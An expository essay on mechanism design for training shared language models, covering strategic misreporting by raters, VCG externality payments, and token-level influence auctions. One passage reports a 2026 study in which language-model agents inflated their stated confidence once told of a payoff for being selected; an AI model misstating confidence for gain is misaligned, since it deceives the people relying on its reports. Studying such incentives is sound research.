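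For example, suppose the children's hospital's true scores were $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0)$. If it and the cancer centre both reported honestly, it would get an average of 0.568. The mixed reply's score of 0.6 is above that average, so the hospital should overstate it, and reporting $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ raises its average to 0.572. If the other party instead had scores of $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$, the hospital's honest average would be 0.786, and it should understate the mixed reply. The hospital therefore has to know roughly what the other party will report to choose which way to misreport, and here it gains very little by doing so.

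The theorem does not imply that every party gains by misreporting. If a party's true scores are all 0 or 1 and the rule requires a maximum of 1, the party has no intermediate score to exaggerate, and the truth is its best report under the KL penalty. The parties with a reason to exaggerate are those with scores between 0 and 1.

### One rater against all the others

In ordinary RLHF, raters compare replies instead of scoring them, but they can still pick the reply they like less. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who do this on purpose. They assume that each reply has measurable features and that a rater's true score for it is a weighted sum of those features. The developer infers each rater's weights from the comparisons and chooses the behaviour with the highest total score. A dishonest rater answers every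 comparison as if their weights were different.

The simplest example has two raters and two replies. Reply A has features (0.5, 0.5) and reply B has (0.75, 0). One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both report honestly, the totals are 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins and each rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater then gets 0.75 and the other gets nothing. In a very similar example, a rater also gains by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the score of the worst-off rater instead of the total.

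Kleine Buening and colleagues then show that one rater can ruin the result for everyone by overstating how much they value a feature that nobody cares about. To illustrate their construction with invented labels and numbers, suppose eleven raters compare replies that differ in accuracy, mentions of a certain brand, and bullet points. Ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about the brand, with a weight of 1. No one cares about bullet points.

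| Reply | Accuracy | Brand | Bullet points | Total, all honest | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong, with a hint of the brand | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

The eleventh rater answers as if it put a weight of 1 on bullet points and 0 on everything else. The wrong reply now wins narrowly. The true total falls from almost 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to that rater. Shrinking the hint of the brand can bring this total as close to zero as one likes.

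The attack works because the two replies differ very little in the feature the liar wants but greatly in another that happens to accompany it. If the liar had exaggerated its interest in the brand, the limit on weights (1 in this version) would have stopped it. The attack also works because the honest raters use only a tenth of the weight the limit allows. If every rater's weights had to have the same overall size, the ten honest raters would outweigh the liar by ten to one, but they could no longer show that their preferences were mild.

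The example also assumes that the developer always gives the top-scoring reply. With a KL penalty and a reference model that favours neither reply, the lie would give each reply a probability of about 50%, which is bad but not ruinous. The example is a worst case. It shows that a developer can't rely on an honest majority of raters to prevent manipulation, but not how often real replies have a feature that a rater could exploit in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using medians instead of sums, so that no single rater can move the result far.

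### Lies that worked on trained models

Sun and colleagues also looked for gains from misreporting in experiments with real models based on Llama-2 7B. In one game, a group that values harmless replies shares an assistant with a group that values funny ones. In the other, the model summarises Reddit posts, and one group values faithfulness to the post while the other values the summary's quality. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

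A full test would require a new training run for every report. To avoid this, the researchers trained one model on each group's reward, averaged the two models' parameters in different proportions, and let the training rule choose the best blend for whatever the groups reported. They tried two lies:

$$\text{size: } w_i' = \alpha\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{polarised scores: } r_i' = \beta\, r_i + (1-\beta)\, r_{-i}$$

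In both cases, a value of 1 means the group reports truthfully. A group can inflate its size with an $\alpha$ above 1 without knowing anything about the other group. A $\beta$ above 1 subtracts the other group's scores from its own, so it has to know what the other group wants. In the three-reply example, $\beta = 2$ turns the children's hospital's scores into $(1.8,\ 0.6,\ -0.6)$, which become $(1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

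In both games, and with every division of members, the group got more of what it valued as $\alpha$ or $\beta$ rose. The group therefore benefited from both kinds of misreporting when there was no charge to offset the gain.

Further simulations with three groups show that one group can hurt the others by exaggerating its size. In one, a group of four values helpfulness, a group of five harmlessness and a group of three humour. When everyone is honest, the first group gets 1.05 out of a possible 4, and the three groups together get 6.94. If the first group claims to have six members, nothing changes. If it claims eight, its benefit jumps to 3.54 and the total drops to 4.68. If it claims twelve, it gets the full 4.00 and the other two groups get nothing. The total falls less when the groups' preferences overlap. In a game where two of the groups value both helpfulness and harmlessness in different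 proportions, one group raises its benefit from 1.03 to 1.60 by tripling its claimed size, and the total falls only from 3.01 to 2.71.

When a rule picks from a limited set of models, a small lie may leave the choice unchanged while a larger one changes it in the liar's favor. A tester who tried only the claim of six members would therefore have missed the gain from claiming eight.

A party can also gain much more by lying about its size than about its tastes, because the limits on scores do not apply to size. In the three-reply example with $\lambda = 1$, the best false scores raise the children's hospital's average to 0.631, while honest scores with a doubled weight raise it to 0.704. A provider can check a hospital's staff numbers against its payroll, but it has no similar record of how much the hospital likes a plain reply.

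### Whether anyone behaves this way

Strategic lying requires a party to have a definite preference and some idea of how its report will change the model. Recent studies suggest that many paid raters lack such a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets in which the same person had rated identical or similar items more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in a similar one.

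These errors do not cancel out, because the less consistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 online participants chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the substituted reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. The result also suggests that people are unlikely to be steering a model through hundreds of comparisons, because they can't reliably recognise their own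 choice a moment later. However, these participants had no stake in the model and so no reason to try to steer it.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that language-model agents stated higher confidence as soon as they were told of a payoff for being selected. Six agents each proposed an answer to a web search and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. A coordinator used the two answers with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept the answers and evidence the same and asked for the confidence again, either neutrally or with a description of the payoff. Stated confidence was 0.218 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the payoff was described (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the agents that honest reports would have left out, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

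A penalty for inaccurate confidence cut the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed, because selection is all or nothing while the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. If selection is worth 0.05 and the penalty for overstating by $d$ is $d^2$, an agent gains from any exaggeration below about 0.22 that gets it selected.

These agents misstated their confidence in an answer, which is not quite the same as misstating a preference, and the prompt stated what they stood to gain. Their reports were also noisy. Even when asked neutrally, the agents gave figures that differed from their first ones by 0.185 on average. The result is still a warning for any arrangement in which parties let software prepare their reports, because the agents exaggerated without a calculator or instructions on how to cheat.

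The closest evidence about people comes from recommender systems. Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and studied how listeners responded to different information about its algorithm and to different incentives. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said that they act strategically on real platforms. Some ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it. However, each user is shaping their own recommendations, and so has far more influence over the result than one rater has over a shared model.

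There seems to be little field evidence of raters deliberately skewing a shared language model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses people who leave extreme online ratings to pull an average their way as a motivating example, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use labelers who might promote their own views. Both are illustrations, not observed cases. Such behaviour would also be hard to document, because the developer doesn't know raters' true preferences.

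The studies of careless raters are a poor guide to how a hospital or an advertiser would act. An organisation that depends on a shared model has a lasting interest in its outputs and can pay someone to work out which report serves the organisation best. A designer should therefore expect more strategic reporting from organisations than from paid raters, and worry more about noise with raters.

The usual remedy for noise may make strategic lying worse. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items and giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. They note that this does not catch a rater who misreads the question in the same way every time. It would also not catch a party that always reports $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$, and that party would gain influence as the provider gave less weight to honest parties whose reports were less consistent.

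## Charging for influence over a fine-tuned model

An externality payment removes the gain from misreporting by billing each party for what its report costs everyone else. Sun and colleagues, who presented their scheme at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, apply it to fine-tuning in five steps:

1. The provider announces how it will train the model and calculate the charges.
2. Each party reports a reward model and its size.
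3. The provider trains one model, $\pi$, on the size-weighted sum of the reported scores, minus the penalty for straying from the reference model. Every party uses this model.
4. For each party $i$, the provider trains another model, $\pi_{-i}$, in the same way but without that party's report.
5. Each party pays once. Its charge is what the others lose by getting $\pi$ instead of $\pi_{-i}$.

To write the charge as a formula, let $W_{-i}$ be the shared objective with party $i$'s scores left out:

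$$W_{-i}(\pi)=\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r_j(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})-W_{-i}(\pi).$$

The charge $p_i$ is never negative, because the model $\pi_{-i}$ maximizes $W_{-i}$ by definition. A party whose report doesn't change the model pays nothing.

The theory covers one question at a time, but a real assistant answers thousands. A provider would therefore have to average the charge over a sample of questions, and agree with the parties on both the sample and how much money one point of average score is worth.

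### Why the truth is the best report

Suppose party $i$ sends any report at all, and the provider trains the model $\pi'$ as a result. The party's net benefit is its true benefit from $\pi'$ minus the charge:

$$w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_i]-p_i=\Bigl[\,w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_i]+W_{-i}(\pi')\Bigr]-W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

The last term depends only on what the others report, so party $i$ can't change it. The expression in brackets is the shared objective, calculated with party $i$'s true scores and true size. The provider chooses the model that maximizes the shared objective for the reports it receives, so party $i$ makes the bracket as large as possible by reporting the truth. This holds even if the other parties lie, because $W_{-i}$ uses whatever they report.

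The same expression shows that an honest party is willing to take part. For truthful scores, $\pi$ does at least as well on the shared objective as $\pi_{-i}$, so the net benefit is at least $w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}}[r_i]$. Sun and colleagues only need the net benefit to be non-negative, but this bound also means that an honest party does at least as well as if it had stayed out and used the other parties' model for free.

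The standard form of this payment, known as VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, applies to objectives that consist only of the participants' benefits. The objective here also includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is not part of any participant's benefit. One way to account for the penalty is to imagine an extra participant who cares only about closeness to the reference model, always reports honestly and never pays.

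Researchers had already used this device in work on data privacy. The exponential mechanism picks an option at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with each option's total score. These probabilities exactly solve the shared objective when the reference model gives every reply the same probability. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) shows that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism truthful for any problem of maximizing social welfare. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains those payments as VCG charges in a game with one more player, who cares only about entropy, or how evenly the probabilities are spread. Huang and Kannan recover ordinary VCG as the extreme case with no privacy protection, which here corresponds to letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero.

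### The charge as a distance between two models

With a KL penalty, the charge has a much simpler form. Earlier, a little algebra turned the shared objective into a constant minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from its best model. The same algebra applies when party $i$ is left out:

$$W_{-i}(\pi)=C_{-i}-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $C_{-i}$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. Setting $\pi=\pi_{-i}$ makes the divergence zero, so $W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})=C_{-i}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

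$$p_i=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{-i}).$$

Each party $i$ pays for how far its report moves the model $\pi$ away from $\pi_{-i}$, the model the others would have had without it. A provider can estimate this by sampling replies from $\pi$ and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under $\pi$ and $\pi_{-i}$, without adding up anyone's losses. However, the formula assumes that $\pi_{-i}$ is the exact optimum for the other parties, which a real training run only approaches.

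In the three-reply example, the children's hospital has true scores of $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ for plain, mixed and detailed replies, and the cancer centre has $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 1)$. Without the children's hospital, the provider would train on the cancer centre's scores alone. At $\lambda=1$, that model gives the three replies probabilities of 21.2%, 31.6% and 47.2%. When both hospitals are honest, each reply has a probability of one third, so the children's hospital pays

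$$\tfrac13\ln\tfrac{0.333}{0.212}+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac{0.333}{0.316}+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac{0.333}{0.472}\approx 0.053.$$

The table adds the charge to the two lies from the earlier example and to a third, in which the hospital reports its scores honestly but claims to be twice its actual size.

| Report by the children's hospital | Its true average score | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6, 0.2), the truth | 0.600 | 0.053 | 0.547 |
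| (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.626 | 0.083 | 0.543 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.631 | 0.112 | 0.519 |
| True scores, doubled size | 0.704 | 0.208 | 0.496 |

Every lie still gets the hospital a model it prefers, but the charge rises by more than the benefit. Claiming to be twice its size leaves the hospital with 0.496, the same as if it had stayed out and used the cancer centre's model for free.

The payment also deters lying when the pull towards the reference model is weaker, where lying was much more profitable without the payment. At $\lambda=0.1$, reporting $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ raises the hospital's charge from 0.292 to 0.668. This increase exceeds what the hospital gains from a model that suits it better, so the hospital's net benefit falls from 0.308 to 0.236.

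When both hospitals in the example report honestly, the final model is identical to the reference model, yet each pays 0.053. They pay because each hospital's report stops the model from moving towards the other's preferences. Both would have been better off keeping the reference model and paying nothing.

### Why the charge is nearly unique

For the shared objective with a KL penalty, a provider has very little choice of strategyproof payment rules, so it has little room to switch to one that takes less compute or is easier to explain.

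To see why, compare two preferences that the children's hospital might truly have: $a=(1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ and $b=(1,\ 0.6,\ 0)$. Write $V_a(b)$ for the benefit that a hospital with preferences $a$ gets from the model trained on report $b$, and $p(b)$ for the charge that goes with that report. If the hospital is to report honestly in both cases, the charges must satisfy

$$V_a(b)-V_a(a)\ \le\ p(b)-p(a)\ \le\ V_b(b)-V_b(a).$$

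The left-hand inequality ensures that a hospital with preferences $a$ cannot gain by reporting $b$, and the right-hand one ensures that a hospital with preferences $b$ cannot gain by reporting $a$. In the example, any strategyproof rule has to charge between 0.026 and 0.034 more for report $b$ than for report $a$. The externality payment is 0.030 higher for $b$.

The two limits move closer together as the reports become more similar. Going from $a$ to $b$ in many small steps narrows the range to a single number. The training rule therefore fixes the difference between the charges for any two reports, and a provider can only add an amount that doesn't depend on the party's own report. Economists call this property payment equivalence.

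This argument requires a path of small steps between any two reports, but sizes are whole numbers, so a hospital can't move gradually from 100 staff to 101. Sun and colleagues solve this with a party that gives every reply the same score. Such a party has no effect on the model whatever its size, so the path can go from the original preferences to equal scores, change the size there, and then go to the new preferences. The proof also requires that small changes in the reports produce only small changes in the model. Sun and colleagues show this for two common measures of distance, KL and $\chi^2$ divergence.

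Two further requirements limit how much the provider can add to the externality payment. If charges may never be negative, the extra amount can't be negative either, because a party that scores all replies equally has an externality payment of zero. The externality payment is therefore the lowest possible charge. If honest parties must also never end up below zero, in some cases the provider can add almost nothing. For example, suppose a party likes only one reply, which the reference model almost never gives, and everyone else prefers another. The party gets almost no benefit from the final model, so even a small extra charge would leave it below zero.

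In other cases the provider has more freedom in what it charges. Given the cancer centre's report in the example, it could add a flat fee of up to 0.31 to the children's hospital's bill, whatever the children's hospital reported, without breaking either requirement. This freedom disappears if a party that stays out can use the others' model for free. A hospital with equal scores then gains nothing by taking part, so even a small fee would drive it away. A provider that can't exclude anyone from the model must therefore charge exactly the externality payment.

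### Errors in the reward models

The proof assumes that the provider trains on exactly the scores each party reports. In practice, a reward model is an estimate, and the provider estimates each party's average score from a sample of replies. Sun and colleagues show that if the score the provider uses for each reply is always within $\epsilon$ of the one a party reported, that party can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

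The factor of two comes from comparing two models. An error of $\epsilon$ in the scores shifts a party's average score for any model by at most $\epsilon$, so the provider may overrate the model it chooses and underrate a better one by as much as $\epsilon$ each. For similar reasons, the errors lower the shared objective by at most $2\epsilon$ times the total size of all the parties.

With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the bound allows a gain from lying of up to 0.1 per member. That is large compared with the losses from lying in the example, where reporting $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ instead of the truth lowers the hospital's net benefit by only 0.028, and reporting $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ lowers it by 0.004. The bound rules out a gain from every lie only when there is no error, although the actual gain may be far below the bound.

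Sun and colleagues suggest that parties will tell the truth when finding the best lie costs more than $2w_i\epsilon$. The argument is more convincing for a small clinic than for a large hospital, because the possible gain grows with the number of members while an analyst's fee does not. The condition on $\epsilon$ is also strict, since it must hold for every possible reply, including strange ones unlike any in the reward model's training data.

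Another difficulty is that VCG normally requires everyone to report all their costs or benefits as numbers, while people find it easier to compare two replies than to score all of them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies how to use VCG when participants give only preference feedback, though it deals with allocating resources rather than training a language model.

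### Objectives that payments cannot support

The proof that honesty is a party's best strategy works only if the shared objective is the sum of that party's benefit and everyone else's. Some designers would prefer to maximize the benefit of the worst-off party, as MaxMin-RLHF does, or the product of the parties' benefits, which economists call Nash welfare. Neither objective is a sum of benefits, so the externality payment doesn't apply.

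For these objectives, there may be no payment rule that works at all. Suppose that there are only two replies, plain and detailed, and that the provider chooses the model whose average score is highest for the worse-off hospital. (To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the pull towards the reference model.) The cancer centre reports scores of $(0,\ 1)$. The children's hospital is in one of two situations:

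| | Size | Scores | Probability of a plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation $a$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| Situation $b$ | 2 | (1, 0.4) | 37.5% |

In situation $b$ the hospital's members are fairly content with detailed replies, so the rule gives them fewer plain ones. But there are twice as many members as in situation $a$, and in total they value a shift towards plain replies more. In situation $b$, reporting $a$ instead of $b$ would raise the hospital's total benefit from 1.25 to 1.40, so the charge for report $a$ must be at least 0.15 higher than the charge for report $b$ to prevent this. In situation $a$, the hospital's benefit is only 0.125 higher if it reports $a$ than if it reports $b$, so it would report $b$ if the charges differed by more than 0.125. No pair of charges meets both conditions. Maximizing the product of the two average scores fails in the same way, with plain-reply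 probabilities of 50% and 17%.

The general test is cycle monotonicity. It applies to every loop, meaning a sequence of possible reports that returns to its starting point. For each step from a report $a$ to the next report $b$, the difference $V_b(b)-V_b(a)$ is how much a party with preferences $b$ gains by telling the truth instead of reporting $a$. A rule passes if these gains sum to zero or more around every loop. In the example, the loop from $a$ to $b$ and back gives $-0.15+0.125=-0.025$, so the rule fails. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a rule has a payment scheme that makes honesty optimal if and only if it passes this test.

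Sun and colleagues note that the condition is hard to check for a new training rule because it covers every possible loop. They leave a simpler test to future work. A failure like the one above depends on which preferences and sizes are possible, so a rule that fails when parties can misstate their sizes might pass when the provider can verify those sizes.

A provider that wants to protect a small clinic can still use a weighted sum. It can give the clinic's benefit extra weight with a multiplier fixed in advance, provided it divides the clinic's externality payment by the same multiplier. The multiplier can't depend on how badly off the clinic turns out to be, so this is a poor substitute for maximizing the benefit of the worst-off party.

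### The cost of the extra training runs

With ten hospitals, the provider has to train eleven models and discard ten. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts that replace the fully trained $\pi_{-i}$ with a benchmark that takes less compute.

One way to avoid extra training is to use saved checkpoints. Training software usually saves copies of the model at intervals, so the provider can search these for the one that best serves the parties other than $i$. Charges still can't be negative, because the final model is one of the copies. But party $i$'s report influenced every copy, so the party can now affect its own benchmark and the proof no longer holds.

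The effect on the charges can be large. In the three-reply example, the two honest hospitals' scores cancel out, so every training checkpoint is the same as the reference model, and both hospitals pay nothing instead of 0.053.

A different example shows how a party could exploit the shortcut. Suppose the children's hospital's true scores are $(0.2,\ 1,\ 0.6)$, the cancer centre's are unchanged, and each checkpoint is the model the same objective would give with a stronger pull towards the reference model. If the children's hospital is honest, its net benefit is 0.698. If it reports a score of 0.4 for detailed replies instead of 0.6, its net benefit rises to 0.702. The lie moves the whole training run away from the cancer centre's favourite reply, so the best checkpoint for the cancer centre is worse than before, and the final model appears to harm the centre less than it does. With a fully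 trained benchmark, the same lie would have reduced the hospital's net benefit by 0.005.

The gain is tiny, and the hospital would need to know the cancer centre's scores and predict how training will proceed to find it. Sun and colleagues argue that this complexity makes manipulation difficult in practice. That seems reasonable for a single round of training, but parties that return every year could learn from their earlier bills.

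The other shortcut is to train each $\pi_{-i}$ as usual but stop early. The benchmark still depends only on the other parties' reports, so honest reporting remains each party's best strategy. In the three-reply example, suppose the provider stops at the model that the cancer centre's scores would give if $\lambda$ were twice as large. The children's hospital's charge falls from 0.053 to 0.040. The reduction is the same whatever the hospital reports, so its incentives don't change.

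If the benchmark's training stops early, charges are no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative. The final model may suit the other parties better than the half-trained benchmark does, in which case the provider has to pay party $i$.

In the extreme case, the provider stops before training begins and uses the reference model as everyone's benchmark. This needs no extra runs and is still strategyproof. If the two hospitals in the example both had scores of $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$, the provider would have to pay each about 0.01, because each one's report helps give the other a better model. The extra training runs are therefore needed only to ensure that the provider never has to pay a party, not to keep the parties honest.

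### When training misses the optimum

Besides shortcuts, imperfect training is another source of error. The proof assumes that the provider finds the model that maximizes the shared objective, but real training finds only a fairly good one. A party might then gain from a false report if it happens to make training produce a model that is better for that party.

Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, showed that this problem is common. They studied auctions for bundles of goods in which finding the best allocation takes too much computation. If the auctioneer uses an approximate method and calculates VCG payments from its results, essentially every reasonable method gives some bidder a reason to lie. They extended this result to objectives with additional terms, like the penalty here. Their remedy is to let participants propose improvements to the result. A hospital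 that found a model with a higher value of the shared objective could then submit it, and would have less reason to lie to obtain it.

*A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) describes an exception, methods that are "maximal in range". These consider only a limited set of outcomes but always find the best one in it. VCG payments remain truthful for them because the original proof applies to the smaller set. However, *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) states that the designer has to define the set without any knowledge of what the participants want. Saved checkpoints don't meet this condition because they depend on the participants' reports.

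A provider could use the exception by preparing a menu of models in advance and choosing among them after receiving the reports. It could then calculate every charge by scoring the models on the menu, without further training. But the best model on the menu may be much worse than one trained for these particular parties.

### What the experiments show about payments

Sun and colleagues used a menu of this kind in their experiments, made up of blended Llama-2 models. Without payments, a group gained by inflating its size and by polarising its scores, the two lies the researchers tested.

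With the externality payment, honesty gave the highest net benefit in every two-group game tested. The three-group games show how large the charges can become. The table adds these charges to the earlier game in which a group of four that values helpfulness exaggerates its size.

| Size claimed by the group of four | Benefit | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
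| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 |

The group loses nothing by claiming six members, so when the menu is finite, an honest report is among the best but not always the only best one. Understating its size didn't help the group either. In another game, a group of three reduced its net benefit from 0.57 to 0.44 by claiming half its true size.

In the 100,000 random games with five groups, doubling a very small lie roughly doubled the average gain in benefit but quadrupled the average loss in net benefit. This matches the theory, since a party's net benefit peaks when it is honest and falls slowly at first as it lies more. The payment therefore gives a party a strong reason to avoid large lies but very little reason to be exact, because it loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly.

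These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The researchers fixed the menu in advance and searched it exhaustively, so the proof already guaranteed that no one could gain by lying. A false report affected only the choice of blend, whereas in the full procedure it would also affect how the provider trains the models. To show whether the guarantee holds in practice, an experiment would need to retrain the model for each false report, with the usual imperfections of training, and search for profitable lies instead of trying two chosen in advance.

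### Charging raters for their opinions

Park and colleagues apply the same idea earlier, before any training. In their scheme, each rater sees several answers to a question and reports a probabilistic opinion, which is a set of percentages showing how much they favour each answer. With two answers, a rater might give 60% to the first and 40% to the second. The developer pools these opinions into one and trains the model on it.

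The pooled opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from the raters' reports. Each rater wants it to be close to their own opinion and pays an externality charge:

$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\,P)\;-\;\min_{q}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\,q).$$

Here $P_j$ is rater $j$'s reported opinion, $P$ is the pooled opinion and $d$ measures distance. The charge is the extra distance that rater $i$'s report imposes on everyone else.

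Suppose one rater's true opinion is (60%, 40%) and another reports (20%, 80%). If $d$ is the KL divergence of the pooled opinion from a rater's own, the developer pools opinions by taking their geometric mean and rescaling it. When the first rater reports truthfully, the pooled opinion is (38%, 62%). They lose 0.098 from disagreement and pay a charge of 0.086, for a total loss of 0.184. If they exaggerate and report (80%, 20%), the pooled opinion becomes (50%, 50%). Their loss from disagreement falls to 0.020, but the charge rises to 0.223, so their total loss is 0.244. If they report nothing, their loss is higher still, at 0.335.

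This scheme takes far less computation than retraining a language model for each party. The developer only has to solve a small minimization problem over a handful of answers, which standard software can do quickly. But the charge covers influence over the training data, not the finished model, so nobody's bill changes if training amplifies or weakens a rater's influence on new questions.

The two schemes also make different assumptions about what people want. In the model of Sun and colleagues, a hospital that slightly prefers plain replies would be happiest if the assistant always gave them. In the model of Park and colleagues, a rater who favors one answer 60–40 would dislike an assistant that always gave that answer. The second assumption suits a rater who thinks both answers have merit, or who wants the assistant to reflect a range of views, but it suits an advertiser much less.

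Park and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal for a family of pooling rules, some of which give more weight to the lowest opinion of each answer and some to the highest. Each rule has its own measure of distance, and the proof assumes that raters' losses follow that measure. A developer who picks a rule because it seems fair therefore can't assume that the matching charge will keep raters honest, since that depends on how much raters mind each kind of disagreement.

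It is also unclear who would collect the money. Park and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't normally charge raters, and suggest that a government could do so through taxes or that a large technology company could build the charge into raters' pay. If a company did this, a rater whose opinion differs from the majority would earn less for the same work, even if they were honest. The paper's experiments, which use summaries of Reddit posts, compare ways of learning and combining raters' preferences and don't include the charges.

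## Auctioning influence token by token

Instead of settling each party's influence during fine-tuning, the token auction of Dütting and colleagues settles it while the software writes the reply:

1. Each party gives the platform a language model and a single bid.
2. The platform runs every party's model on the text so far. Party $i$'s model returns $p_i$, its probabilities for the next token.
3. An aggregation rule uses the bids to combine these into one distribution, $q$.
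4. The platform draws a token from $q$, appends it to the text and works out what each party owes for it.
5. The platform repeats steps 2 to 4, with the same bids, until the text ends.

A language model can write text that serves several bidders at once. For example, an airline that flies to Hawaii and a resort there can both gain from one sentence that advertises them together. Letting the highest bidder write the whole text would be simpler, but it would not use this ability.

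The parties in this auction can choose only their bids. Dütting and colleagues assume that the platform already knows the models, arguing that nobody understands them well enough to falsify token probabilities to their own advantage.

### Comparing distributions

In the fine-tuning schemes, a party could report a score for every reply. A language model provides less information, because it gives the party's favourite distribution over next tokens but not how much the party would dislike any other distribution.

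Suppose a party's model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.4). The party would presumably prefer (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), since both give the first token too much weight and (0.8, 0.2) gives it more. But it isn't clear whether the party would prefer (0.8, 0.2) or (0.5, 0.5), because (0.5, 0.5) is closer to its own probabilities but (0.8, 0.2) gives more weight to the token it favours.

Dütting and colleagues therefore rank only the clear cases. A party prefers $q$ to $q'$ if, for every token $t$,

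$$|q(t)-p_i(t)|\le|q'(t)-p_i(t)|\quad\text{and}\quad (q(t)-p_i(t))\,(q'(t)-p_i(t))\ge 0.$$

A party ranks one token distribution at least as high as another only if the first puts every token's probability at least as close to the party's ideal as the second does, and on the same side of it. This ranking is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of distributions unranked. Results proved from it also hold for any more detailed preference that agrees with it on the pairs it does rank.

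### Which auctions make sense

With so little known about preferences, Dütting and colleagues can't define a truthful bid. They ask for two weaker properties instead, and relate them to a third:

- **Payment monotonicity:** with the others' bids fixed, one bid costs a party at least as much as another exactly when it gets the party a distribution it likes at least as well.
- **Consistent aggregation:** if one bid gets a party a strictly better distribution than another for some bids by the others, it gets one at least as good for all bids by the others.
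- **Monotone aggregation:** a higher bid always gets a party a distribution it likes at least as well.

Without the first property, a party could sometimes get a better distribution for less money by changing its bid. Without the second, it would have to guess the others' bids to know which of its own bids was stronger.

Their main theorem is that any auction with the first two properties is strategically equivalent to one with monotone aggregation and monotone payments. Two auctions are strategically equivalent if relabelling each party's bids turns one into the other, with the same distributions and charges. For example, an auction could weight each model by $1/(1+b_i)$, so that lower bids buy more influence and cost more. Replacing each bid $b_i$ with $1/(1+b_i)$ turns this into an auction where higher bids buy more influence. A designer can therefore consider only monotone rules.

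The proof first shows that payment monotonicity makes any two of a party's possible outcomes comparable, because their prices can be ranked. Consistency then keeps the ranking of the party's bids the same whatever the others do, so the designer can relabel the bids in order of rank. The original proof requires bids to be rational numbers, which covers any bid in dollars and cents. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) includes an extension to all real-valued bids. Google's Gemini model wrote the extension under the guidance of two researchers, one of them a designer of the token auction. The extension assumes that a party is never indifferent between two different distributions. This is a serious restriction, because a party that judges distributions by their KL divergence from its ideal will often be indifferent.

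### Two ways to mix models

The linear rule averages the parties' probabilities, weighted by their bids:

$$q(t)=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

The linear rule is monotone. When a party raises its bid, the combined distribution moves in a straight line towards that party's ideal, so every token's probability gets closer to what the party wants without overshooting. The rule also takes little compute, because the platform can pick one party at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, and draw the token from that party's model alone. The platform needs the other models only to calculate the charges.

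The log-linear rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and then rescales:

$$q(t)\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(t)^{\,b_i/B},\qquad B=\sum_i b_i.$$

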